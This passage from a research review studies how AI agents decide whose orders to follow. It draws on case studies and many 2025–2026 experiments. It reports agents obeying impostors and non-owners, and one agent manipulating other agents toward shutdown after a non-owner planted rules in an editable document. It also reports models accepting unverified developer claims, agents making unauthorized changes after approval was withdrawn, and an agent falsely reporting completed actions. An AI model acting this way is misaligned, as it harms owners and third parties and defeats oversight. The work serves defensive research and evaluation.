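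### Whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive

According to Shapira and colleagues, agents by default obey whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively because they have "no stakeholder model". Such a model would represent whom the agent serves, whom it is dealing with, whom its actions might affect and what it owes each of them.

They cite four cases: the file requests from strangers, Jarvis's disclosure of Danny's mail, the quarrel with Alex and the false Chris. The first fits poorly, since Natalie's requests to Doug and Mira were neither urgent nor coercive. She may have been the most recent speaker, but that is true of anyone who has just made a request. The quarrel with Alex is also ambiguous. Ash dropped its promise to leave as soon as Chris told it to stay, perhaps because Chris was its owner or because he had spoken last.

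The hypothesis also combines a claim about what agents lack with a claim about how they behave. An agent could represent its owner accurately and still follow someone else. Gemma did something similar in Kariyappa and Suh's tests, where it detected conflicts between instructions almost perfectly but often followed the wrong instruction.

Shapira and colleagues call instructions and data "fundamentally indistinguishable" because a model receives both as tokens. Yu and colleagues' results count against a literal reading, since their probes distinguished the two even when the command's words were identical. But a statistical difference in the activations can't verify who is speaking, so a secure identity check still has to come from outside the model.

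There is partial evidence that models follow the most recent instruction. When Laddha and colleagues put conflicting instructions from the user, a tool and saved notes in both orders, the Qwen 3 models followed the later one 69% to 89% of the time. In gpt-oss, order made little difference when the user's line and a saved note arrived in separate messages. When two instructions shared a message, every model usually followed the first. Recency is therefore too simple a rule, although it describes some models well when people write separate messages. The experiment had only one user, so it did not include rival speakers.

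Evidence about the other two parts is less direct. Urgency reduced rule compliance in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, but the agent didn't have to choose between people. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may favour assertive wording when users conflict. Their benchmark is a good starting point for a test because it gives simulated users explicit levels of authority and scores whether a model accepts the right requests. In its test of conflicting instructions, all the requests arrive together, so a test of recency would have to spread them over separate messages.

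A direct test would have Marta and Owen give the choir's agent incompatible orders in separate messages. The system prompt would identify Marta as the owner, and the harness would report both account numbers. The researchers would vary who spoke last, whose message was urgent and whose message contained a threat or a reproach, which makes eight combinations. They would also swap the two orders, in case the agent simply preferred one action, and score the agent's tool calls. The results would then fit an equation such as

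log-odds that Owen's order wins = a + r·R + u·U + c·C

where R is +1 if Owen spoke last and −1 if Marta did. U and C record urgency and coercion in the same way. Because each advantage goes to both people equally often, a measures the effect of ownership. If agents follow only the three cues, a will be zero. If they respect ownership, it will be strongly negative.

The truth could easily lie between the two. Suppose r is 1 and u and c are both 0.5. If a is zero, Owen's order wins 88% of the time when he has all three advantages and 12% when Marta has them. If a is −1, the figures are 73% and 5%. In the second case, the agent gives weight to ownership, but a non-owner with all three advantages still usually wins. An agent might also do nothing and ask Marta, and the researchers should count that outcome separately. Laddha and colleagues found that models rarely mention a conflict. By their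 keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two competing instructions flagged the conflict or hedged.

This test would still cover only part of a stakeholder model, since an agent may owe something to people who never write to it. In another version, Owen could order the agent to post Ruth's medical details while she is absent. Running the owner probe during the same conversations would help explain any failures. If the probe distinguished Marta from Owen while the agent obeyed Owen, the agent would have the information but fail to act on it. If the probe didn't distinguish them, the model might never have compared the account numbers, or it might have stored the result in a form that a linear probe can't read.

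## How long a change of authority lasts

Suppose the choir's agent has begun moving rehearsals for Owen, although its owner, Marta, has reserved calendar changes for herself. The harm depends partly on how stable this change of authority is, and it can be unstable in three ways.

The change is reversible if someone else can undo it in the same conversation. For instance, Marta might write that only she may move rehearsals, and the agent then refuses Owen. The change is inconsistent if the agent sometimes obeys Owen and sometimes refuses him, either because he worded the order differently or because the agent's response varied by chance. It is temporary if it disappears when the session ends.

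An agent can be unstable in one of these ways and stable in the others. It might obey Owen every time until the session ends and then forget him, or keep a note about him for months and act on it half the time. Marta needs to know which has happened, because starting a new session undoes a temporary change but may not undo one saved in the agent's memory files.

### One message from the owner

During the quarrel with Alex, Ash spent more than an hour promising to leave the Discord server. Chris, its owner, then wrote that the server was Ash's and that Ash should remove anyone who wanted it to leave. Ash immediately agreed to stay. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the whole escalation took place in "a space the owner could collapse at will".

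That claim is too strong for one episode. The episode shows that an owner can reverse an hour of commitments with a single message, but not how often this would work or why it worked here. Ash may have complied because Chris was the owner, because he spoke last, or because he asked for something easy, since Ash only had to stop promising to leave. Agreeing to stay also didn't restore the researchers' details, which Ash had already deleted from its notes.

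Easy reversal protects the owner only if the agent knows who the owner is. A few days later, somebody successfully impersonated Chris in a private channel, and Ash would presumably have given the impostor's message the same weight as one from Chris. An impostor could then cancel the owner's real restrictions as quickly as Chris cancelled Alex's demands. Making the agent slower to change course wouldn't solve this, because it would delay the real owner too. A test of reversibility therefore needs to include both an owner and an impostor, and check that the agent reverses course only for the owner.

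### After the pressure stops

Chris gave Ash a new order. An agent may not return to its earlier behaviour if the pressure merely ends or the person responsible withdraws it.

The most direct experiment on this concerns facts rather than authority. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, gave seven small open-weights models multiple-choice questions while a scripted user argued for a particular wrong answer, more insistently each time. The script then tried to repair the conversation. The main measure is

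residue = P(wrong answer after the repair) − P(same wrong answer with no pressure at all)

A residue of zero means that the model has returned to where it would have been without the pressure. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9.1% without pressure and 91.5% under pressure. After the user asked it to ignore the earlier pressure, the probability was still 75.0%, a residue of about 66 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B's probability rose from 9.6% to 92.6% under pressure and fell to 10.7% after the request, a residue of about 1 percentage point.

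Seven models and two benchmarks make 14 pairs. The table shows how many of them each repair restored.

| Repair | Pairs restored, of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction warns about the pressure | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A rebuilt account of the facts replaces the conversation | 12 |
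| The messages containing the pressure disappear | 14 |

The verbal repairs worked slightly better than the low numbers suggest. A pair counts as restored only if it nearly matches the unpressured results on five measures, including accuracy to within one percentage point, so a pair can fail even when most of the effect of the pressure is gone. But the remaining effect was often large. Across all 14 pairs, the models still preferred the user's wrong answer on 41.2% of questions after the user asked them to ignore the pressure.

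Removing only the most insistent messages did not help much either. In five pairs with large residues, the average residue was 46 points with the full history, 41 without the most insistent message and 28 without the two most insistent. It fell to zero only when all the pressure was removed.

The conversations also contained the model's own replies, many of which agreed with the user. Shnaidman points out that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from that of the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the replies, because it reports that models' performance on maths problems spread over several messages partly recovered when the researchers removed the models' earlier answers. If agents behave similarly, Ash's apologies and promises may have kept the quarrel going as much as Alex's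 complaints did.

How long a changed answer lasts may also depend on the kind of pressure that changed it. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested GPT-4o with ten turns of repeated pressure after it had made a correct medical decision. Plain disagreement changed the answer most often, in 22.7% of cases, but usually for only about one turn. Pressure towards a named wrong answer changed it less often, but the model then tended to keep the new answer. By analogy, an agent might recover more easily from "you're wrong about who is in charge" than from "Owen is in charge". The pressure continued throughout the experiment, so the results can't show what happens after it stops.

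Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested something closer to a change of authority by editing the system prompt in the middle of a task. An agent ran a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps with instructions to maximize profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions, left the history in place and ran 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models they tested switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched.

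So an instruction from the highest rank doesn't always change what the agent has been doing. But the test was harder than most real corrections. An owner who takes back control would normally announce it, whereas the edit replaced the old goal without notice, so the model's history made it look as if it had ignored its instructions from the start.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to give an agent a false owner, restore the real one and then measure whether the agent obeys the real owner again. Shnaidman's subtraction would work for such an experiment. The residue would be the rate at which the choir's agent obeys Owen after Marta's correction, minus the rate at which it obeys him in a conversation where he never gained any influence.

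Such an experiment should also continue after the correction, because its effect may wear off. *Drift No More?* (2025) studied how far a model's behaviour in a long conversation departs from that of a reference model. The gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing indefinitely, and the paper describes it with

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η − δ

where D(t) is the gap at turn t, g is the systematic pull of the conversation, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder.

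In an invented example without random variation, suppose the pull on the gap D is 0.2 × (0.5 − D) each turn, which draws it towards 0.5. One reminder cuts the gap from 0.5 to 0.3, but five turns later it is back at 0.43. A weaker reminder that cuts the gap by 0.04 every turn would hold it at 0.3. If authority behaves like this, Chris's single message might not have kept working through another hour of complaints, and an owner might do better with a short reminder every turn than with one firm intervention.

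### Rules that worked about half the time

On 11 February, a non-owner called Negev persuaded Ash to help write a document of rules for running its Discord server. Negev could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions to it. When Negev reminded Ash of the rules, Ash refused to act on them about half the time.

Each time Ash refused, Negev reworded the instruction, sometimes in response to Ash's reasons, and Ash eventually complied every time. Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server, including Natalie.

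Shapira and colleagues report that Ash's response depended on how an instruction was worded, not only on what it asked for. Jarvis showed the same weakness in handling the Social Security number. Rewording should have made no difference, because Negev had no more authority after a refusal than before it.

Chance may have contributed too, but the researchers give no counts and don't say whether Negev ever repeated an instruction in exactly the same words. Ash needed better rules about what to refuse if the wording decided the outcome, but if chance did, Ash might refuse correctly one day and comply the next even if nothing had changed.

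An owner who tests the agent only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If a badly compromised agent has an independent 50% chance of refusing in each test, it will still pass three tests in a row one time in eight.

### A policy with no saved record

Mira changed its policy in the owner's favour. Natalie had asked both Mira and Doug to move a file, and only Mira had complied. When Andy, their owner, later reminded the two agents to deal with their email, each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Natalie was probing their file systems. Mira asked Andy for guidance and announced that it would stop carrying out file requests from Natalie.

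Natalie had lost some of her influence over Mira, at least in that conversation. But the researchers found no lasting entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it is unclear whether Mira would have followed it later. They do not report testing this with another request from Natalie.

The missing entry doesn't prove that the policy was lost. Mira's announcement was still in the Discord channel, where a later session might read it, and Mira might have refused the next request for some other reason. Still, before OpenClaw compresses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save important information, which gives the agent a chance to record such a policy.

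Mira did save other things about Natalie. In a separate test, Natalie asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. A non-owner could therefore get a lasting record just by asking, yet Mira apparently didn't record its decision to be more careful with Natalie.

Forgetting can therefore remove an agent's caution as well as the pressure on it, as it did when Ash met the false Chris in a new channel. But saving every change would also preserve bad ones. Mira's new policy came from a warning by Doug, another agent with no authority over Mira. If that warning had been mistaken or malicious, a saved policy would have kept Mira from helping a legitimate correspondent. Shapira and colleagues ask whether agents should need their owner's approval for changes like this.

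### What a long conversation changes

Mira's announcement also raises the question of whether an agent acts on what it says. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Control Illusion*, measured both what models say and what they do in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate or listen to persuasion for ten rounds, and then asked the same questions again. In a separate test of behaviour, the model had to choose an action or tool that implied one position or the other. The table shows how often the models' stated answers and behaviour changed after a debate.

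| Model | Stated position changed | Action changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |

Claude changed its actions more often than its stated positions, while the other three models did the reverse. In tests with GPT-5 and Claude, stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, but actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. An agent that has begun to act for someone else may therefore still give the right answer when its owner asks whom it works for.

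A model can change its stated positions even when nobody argues with it. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political questions. Hiding the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the effect, which suggests that it came more from the text as a whole than from a few facts. If so, an owner can't expect to undo the change by deleting one bad line.

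Effects on later work may be much weaker. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) studied how agents behaved in coding and web tasks after an attempt to persuade them. Their behaviour varied so much between runs that most differences were hard to interpret. On the web tasks, the agents worked longer than in one comparison condition but about as long as in the other, whether or not the persuasion had succeeded. Persuasion may mainly affect choices about its own subject. In that case, an agent that had come to defer to Owen about the calendar would not necessarily defer to him about the mailing list.

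*Inherited Goal Drift* shows that accumulated context can also affect a model that did not help produce it. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps despite messages urging them to abandon it. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally strayed further. Versions of Gemini and Claude with extended reasoning often identified the right goal but struggled to return to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

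Replacing the model is therefore not a reliable remedy if the new model reads the old conversation. An owner also cannot rely on obedience to role tags alone when choosing the replacement. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it readily continued the other model's mistakes.

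These experiments measure behaviour while the earlier text is still in the context window. Geng, Chen and colleagues say they measured the changes immediately, and they leave open how long the changes last or whether later conversation would reverse them. Whether a change lasts into the next session depends mainly on what the harness carries over.

### Changes that outlast the conversation

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that planted instructions usually affect only one session if an agent has no lasting memory. If the agent saves the instructions and later retrieves them, a single manipulation can influence many sessions. The risk grows as the agent reads more outside messages. For example, if each message independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving something harmful in memory that the agent will later retrieve, the chance that at least one of 1,000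 messages does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

Negev's rules lasted even though Ash's obedience did not, because Ash had saved a link to the document in its memory file. Negev therefore didn't have to win Ash over again in every session. When Ash refused, it left the link in place, so Negev could try again with new wording. The link stayed the same when the document changed, so Chris could have compared Ash's memory file from one week to the next without noticing the change. Ash also explained the document to other agents and gave them the link, without anyone telling it to.

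Deleting the saved link early may protect an owner more than training the agent to refuse more often. If an agent consults such a document once a day and obeys it half the time, it will obey about 15 times in 30 days. Training that halves that rate of obedience would reduce the total to seven or eight, while deleting the link after two days would reduce it to about one.

A change can also last after the agent stops believing what led to it. The person who posed as Chris needed Ash to accept the false identity for only one conversation, during which Ash overwrote the files that future sessions would read. A new session would have loaded the altered files even if it recognized the impostor. Changes to the operating instructions matter more than changes to an old daily log entry, because the model reads the instructions on every turn, while the log entry may have no effect unless the agent searches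 for it.

Permissions can last as well, often outside the text the model reads. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that a permission given for one purpose can gradually extend to another, and that one user's access rights can spread to someone else. Agents that start every task afresh avoid both problems only because their permissions reset. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that approvals users had given to agents could remain usable after the context that justified them had changed, which made later attacks more likely to succeed. Chris's message to Ash had a similar weakness. He wanted to end one quarrel, but he told Ash to remove anyone who wanted it gone, and he set no end date.

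An owner can withdraw a permission, but the agent may not find out. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested agents on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to records or services. The system prompt allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorized change. It leaves out Claude Fable 5 runs that the provider's safety filter blocked.

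| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Many of the failures without a signal were unavoidable because the agent had no way to learn that the approval was gone. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the agent could have found this out with its ordinary tools, and the four models with complete results still made between 8 and 13 unauthorized changes each. Only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. In the notice condition, 12 of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change before a notice could arrive.

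The notices worked far better than the verbal repairs in Shnaidman's experiment. This may be partly because three of these models are much newer and more capable. The situations also differed. The system prompt already had a clear rule for the fact that a notice reported, and nobody had spent the conversation arguing against it. These agents had to give up one permission, whereas an agent that has deferred to Owen all week has to stop treating him as someone who can give it orders.

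An agent can change its decision without undoing what it has already done, so the timing of a correction also matters. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested AI coordinators that consult other agents and see which model each one supposedly runs on. In 48.8% of tasks, consulting all four agents produced no evidence against any of the answers, so nothing prompted the coordinator to reconsider. When such evidence arrived before the coordinator's first action, the risk from a bad answer still spread in 13.4% of tasks. When it arrived later, the risk spread in 56.5% of tasks, even though the coordinator eventually changed its decision. Tasks with late corrections may have been harder, so timing might not explain the whole difference.

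## Checking identity within a conversation

An owner can undo someone else's influence over an agent only if the agent believes that the owner is who they say they are. If the harness supplies no account number that the agent can trust, or somebody may have stolen the account, the agent can question the person, ask for proof or consult another agent. These checks can make the agent more confident without making it more likely to be right.

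### A test the model writes and marks

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped develop them. None accepted this claim on the user's word. They then asked each model to write ten questions that would distinguish one of its developers from an ordinary user. If a model did so, they supplied detailed answers and asked for a verdict. They had prepared the answers separately, from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and gave the models no staff record, login or other credential.

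| Model | Response to the request for a test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to write one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Wrote one, but said it could show only knowledge | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote and marked one | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote and marked one | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote and marked one | Accepted the user as its developer |

Claude said it could ask about internal details but had nothing to check the answers against. Qwen and Mistral had the same problem. Mistral asked for the name of an undisclosed dataset and for private details of its deployment, then judged the replies consistent with what a developer would know. Qwen decided the answers went beyond public knowledge, greeted the user as a member of the original team and offered to help with the code. Both had said "cannot verify" at the start and could have given the same answer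 again.

This is false authentication, because the models accepted an identity that no trusted evidence supported. Like a display name that anyone can copy, passing the test proves little if impostors can do it as easily as real developers. The model has no answer key, so it can judge only whether an answer sounds right. An impostor can find plausible answers in published papers or get them from another model. A real developer might even do worse than an impostor, because a true answer about something the model has never encountered could sound wrong.

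Harder questions would not solve this. The same model chooses the questions, decides what counts as a good answer and judges the reply, so a mistaken belief about what developers know would affect all three steps. A question works better when the answer comes from outside the conversation. Marta, for example, could store in the choir agent's instructions a phrase that only she knows. A stranger would almost always guess wrong. But the phrase would protect her only until the agent disclosed it, as Jarvis disclosed the Social Security number.

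These tests included no real developers and no impostors who gave poor answers, so it is unclear whether the models judged the content of the answers or would have passed anyone who wrote long, confident ones.

The false identity did not change the permissions that Abbas and Xu tested. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral is self-reported. When the researchers asked whether the verdict gave the user any new access, both models said no. Llama refused concrete requests, including for internal network addresses and secret keys. But it began to claim that it could see its own hidden settings, and it described server equipment that did not match the Windows computer it was running on. The researchers treat these claims as inventions rather than leaks.

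An agent could treat such a verdict as permission if its harness saved a summary of the conversation. In a later session, the agent might read that the user was a verified developer without seeing that the verification was a quiz. Abbas and Xu warn of this but did not observe it. They also don't report how many times they repeated each run, so their results don't establish failure rates or show whether Claude's refusal was typical.

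### The owner who said he was locked out

On 3 February, Gabriele, a participant in the February study, emailed Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, from his personal address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had stolen his login details and now controlled his email and Discord accounts. He asked the agents to stop listening to this "fake Andy" while he recovered the accounts.

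Both agents refused immediately. Mira noted that the message was urgent, appealed to authority and asked the agent to distrust established contacts. Gabriele offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, but Doug replied that accepting them would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". This objection is sound and applies equally to a user who suggests that a model write a quiz to check the user's identity.

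The agents then asked for confirmation on Discord. Andy's account replied that he was still himself, and both agents accepted this as proof. Shapira and colleagues call the check circular, because the email had said that a thief controlled that account, and a thief would have given the same reply.

Some invented numbers show how little the reply was worth. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a thief controls Andy's account. If one does, the real Andy sends an email like this half the time. If none does, somebody fakes such an email 2% of the time. Once the email arrives, the probability of a theft is

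(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 20%

If Andy and a thief are equally likely to answer that everything is fine, the probability of theft is still 20% after the answer. The email is probably false, so the agents would be right to reject it, but a 20% chance of theft is a good reason to delay anything irreversible that the Discord account asks for. According to Shapira and colleagues, neither agent seriously considered that the email might be genuine. Mira listed a compromised account as one of three possibilities but did not reason through any of them.

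Doug and Mira also compared notes on Discord, and one of them called their agreement "good redundancy". Agreement is valuable when two judges tend to make different mistakes. If each is wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, both are wrong one time in a hundred. But these agents ran on the same model, relied on the same Discord account and read each other's conclusions. If the account had been stolen, both would have made the same mistake, and each would have taken the other's agreement as support.

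The story could easily have been true. The thief would then have reassured the agents on Discord, and the real Andy would have had only an unfamiliar email address and the kinds of proof that Doug had already ruled out. Andy could not have regained the agents' trust through conversation and would have needed another method, such as using his administrator access to the machines they ran on.

### Strictness and discrimination

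The agents were right to refuse Gabriele, who was an impostor, but an agent that never believed anyone would also have refused. To find out whether an agent can distinguish owners from impostors, a tester also has to know how it treats real owners.

Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of real owners whom the agent accepts and F the share of impostors whom it accepts. Then

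d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 5% becomes −1.64. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is discriminability, or how well the agent tells owners from impostors. d′ is 0 when the agent accepts both equally often. The second, c, is response bias. Here, a negative c means the agent accepts people readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to.

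Consider two invented agents.

| | Owners accepted | Impostors accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient agent | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Strict agent | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |

For the lenient agent, d′ is 1.645 − (−0.524), or about 2.17. For the strict agent, it is 0.524 − (−1.645), also about 2.17. The strict agent lets in far fewer impostors, but it is no better at telling them from owners.

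The theory assumes that each message gives the agent some level of confidence that the sender is the owner. These levels form one bell curve for owners' messages and another for impostors'. The owners' average is higher, but the curves overlap, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. The agent accepts any sender whose message puts its confidence above a threshold. Raising the threshold turns away more impostors and more owners without moving the curves. To move them apart, the agent needs better evidence or has to make better use of the evidence it has.

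Strictness can still be worthwhile. In the earlier choir example, 505 messages carried Marta's name, and 5 of them came from an impostor. The lenient agent would accept 475 of Marta's 500 messages and, on average, 1.5 of the impostor's. The strict agent would accept 350 of hers and 0.25 of the impostor's. On average, then, the strict agent would obey the impostor 1.25 fewer times but turn Marta away 125 more times. That is worthwhile only if obeying an impostor does more than 100 times as much harm as turning Marta away, which is plausible for an order to wipe the agent's memory but not for a question about Thursday's rehearsal.

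### What a stricter system prompt does

An owner who worries about impostors might tell the agent to be more careful. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested a similar idea on harmful requests. They gave 13 models a mix of safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, including prompts that told the model to answer directly, refuse, ask for clarification or rely on evidence. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version and a version that added a default for doubtful cases.

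In this experiment, H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refused, and F is the share of safe requests that it refused, so a lower c means the model was more ready to refuse. The table shows partial η², which measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variation each factor explains after allowing for the others.

| What varied | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
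| The kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| The clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Both measures varied widely between models, while the system prompt mainly changed how readily models refused. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering. Clearer prompts lowered the average c from 0.506 to 0.363, but d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that could be due to chance. For a model with these averages, clearer prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4.6% to 5.8%.

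Prompts to rely on evidence did not improve discrimination either. The average d′ was 2.25 with these prompts and 2.46 with prompts to answer directly.

The ten open-weights models received 850 requests under each prompt, but the three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30, so the evidence about them is much weaker. The analysis also counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. An agent that doubts a sender's identity often does better to ask a question than to obey or refuse, so a test of identity checks should score questions separately.

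These requests differed in content, not in who sent them, so the results apply to impostors only by analogy. The analogy is still useful for interpreting claims about defensive prompts. Varonis reported that email-safety instructions reduced successful attacks on its agent. The instructions may have helped the agent recognize impostors, or they may just have made it more reluctant to help anyone. To tell which, we would need to know how the agent treated real colleagues.

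### True and false corrections

A similar problem arises when a user tells a model that it has made a mistake. The user may be right, so a model that never gives way is as flawed as one that always does. Most of the persistence studies described earlier measured how often models abandon correct answers. Two studies from 2026 also measured how often models accept true corrections.

*Correction or Manipulation* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions that each model answered the same way every time. Each model's set included up to 150 questions it got right and up to 150 it got wrong. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to the questions the model had got right and for the right answer to those it had got wrong, using the same words in both cases. The user might simply disagree, claim expertise, repeat the demand or cite a textbook that the model could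 not consult. The table shows how often each model gave way to a user who claimed expertise.

| Model | Gave way when the user was wrong | Gave way when the user was right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5.3% | 55.5% | 1.72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 |
| Ministral 3B | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.84 |
| Ministral 8B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 0.75 |
| Ministral 14B | 74.7% | 90.2% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 92.0% | 0.48 |
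| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 98.6% | 0.23 |

Llama accepted almost every correction, whether true or false. A study that tested only true corrections would have ranked it first. Its acceptance rates are so close to 100% that its d′ is unreliable. The two GPT-6 models were best at telling true corrections from false ones, but they rejected about two in five true corrections from a user who claimed expertise.

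GPT-6 Luna Pro also provides a real counterpart to the two invented agents. When the user repeated the demand over five turns instead of claiming expertise, the model gave way to 21.3% of false corrections and 82.8% of true ones. Its d′ was 1.72 in both conditions, so repetition didn't change how well it judged who was right, but c fell from 0.73 to −0.07, which means it gave way more readily.

Citations did more harm. Compared with plain disagreement, they made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four worse at telling true corrections from false ones. Only the false corrections cited invented textbooks, so a model that could recognize real books had an advantage. DeepSeek still gave in to 97.3% of the false corrections and 92.7% of the true ones, though chance could explain the difference.

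Stronger wording did little to make models give way, and the GPT-6 models gave way less often when the user's statement was more forceful. In almost every condition where the pressure rose over three turns, models were most likely to give way at the first challenge. Tang and colleagues found that Gemini became more likely to collapse after several turns, but their simulated user brought new arguments each time, while the users in the experiment described here gave no reasons.

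Basta and colleagues also tried a remedy on three of the models, telling each to treat insistence or claimed status only as a reason to recheck its answer, and to change the answer only if an argument or the recheck supported the change. When the user claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna's acceptance of false corrections fell from 6.7% to 0.7%, but its acceptance of true ones also fell, from 60.8% to 31.9%. Llama's acceptance of false corrections fell from 97.3% to 10.7% and of true ones from 98.6% to 38.0%. Ministral 3B accepted false corrections more often than before. Only Llama reliably improved at telling true corrections from false ones, and part of that gain may reflect how extreme its original rates were. The instruction mostly made models harder to persuade, as the stricter prompts did in the experiment on unsafe requests.

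Pressure from other agents has been at least as hard for models to judge. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weights models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the supposed answers of six peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer, an increase of 47 percentage points. Unanimous peers had a smaller effect when they were right, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected by 19 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

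The design exaggerates this contrast. In the divided group, three peers already gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making all six peers right added three votes to an existing lead, while making them all agree on a wrong answer removed that lead and gave one wrong option five more votes. Qu and colleagues add that the questions the models initially got wrong were harder, so the models may have needed reasons rather than just an answer. The same objection about difficulty applies to the experiment by Basta and colleagues. Results also varied greatly by model. When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers, compared with 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B.

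The models did no better when Qu and colleagues asked them to reflect on the conversation before giving a final answer. When all the peers agreed, reflection reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% and beneficial ones from 52.7% to 33.4%. Applying the formulas to these pooled rates gives a d′ of about −0.3 without reflection and −0.2 with it, so the models discriminated poorly either way, while c rose from −0.2 to 0.3. A second agent that reflects on the first one's opinion, as Doug and Mira did, may become less likely to change its answer without getting better at judging when it should.

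### When the model receives a verified result

The other experiment by Basta and colleagues tested the models' actions. Each model worked as a customer-support agent that could change the email address on an account only if the system reported that the user had entered a valid code. Users without a valid code repeated the request, claimed expertise, cited sources or said that others agreed.

Five of the seven models never made an unauthorized change in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the requests with a valid code. Their d′ was more than 5 by the same formula, counting zero failures as half of one. Llama was one of these five, although it had given in to nearly every false correction in the first experiment. Concessions about facts therefore poorly predicted whether a model would break this rule.

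The tasks were different, but the most likely reason for the improvement is that the models no longer had to judge the user. The policy instructed them to rely on a trusted result to decide which requests to grant. Systems outside the conversation can supply such results, but in this experiment the result appeared as a labelled line in the user's first message. The researchers did not test whether the models would detect a forged result.

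Two small models did worse. Ministral 3B changed the address without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of which included a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely made unauthorized changes, but it refused half of the requests with a valid code, and in a fifth of them it told the user that it had made the change when it hadn't. A test that measured only security would have missed both faults. In 1,260 conversations, repetition never led any model to make an unauthorized change. All the scenarios came from one template, so the results may not apply to less clear-cut rules.

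### Requests for more caution

Without a trusted result, an agent can vary how much proof it asks for depending on the request. A common rule of thumb is that a request for more caution needs less proof than a request for less caution. If someone using Marta's name asks the choir's agent to stop sharing the singers' phone numbers, the agent can probably agree, but it should confirm that the person is Marta before agreeing to publish them.

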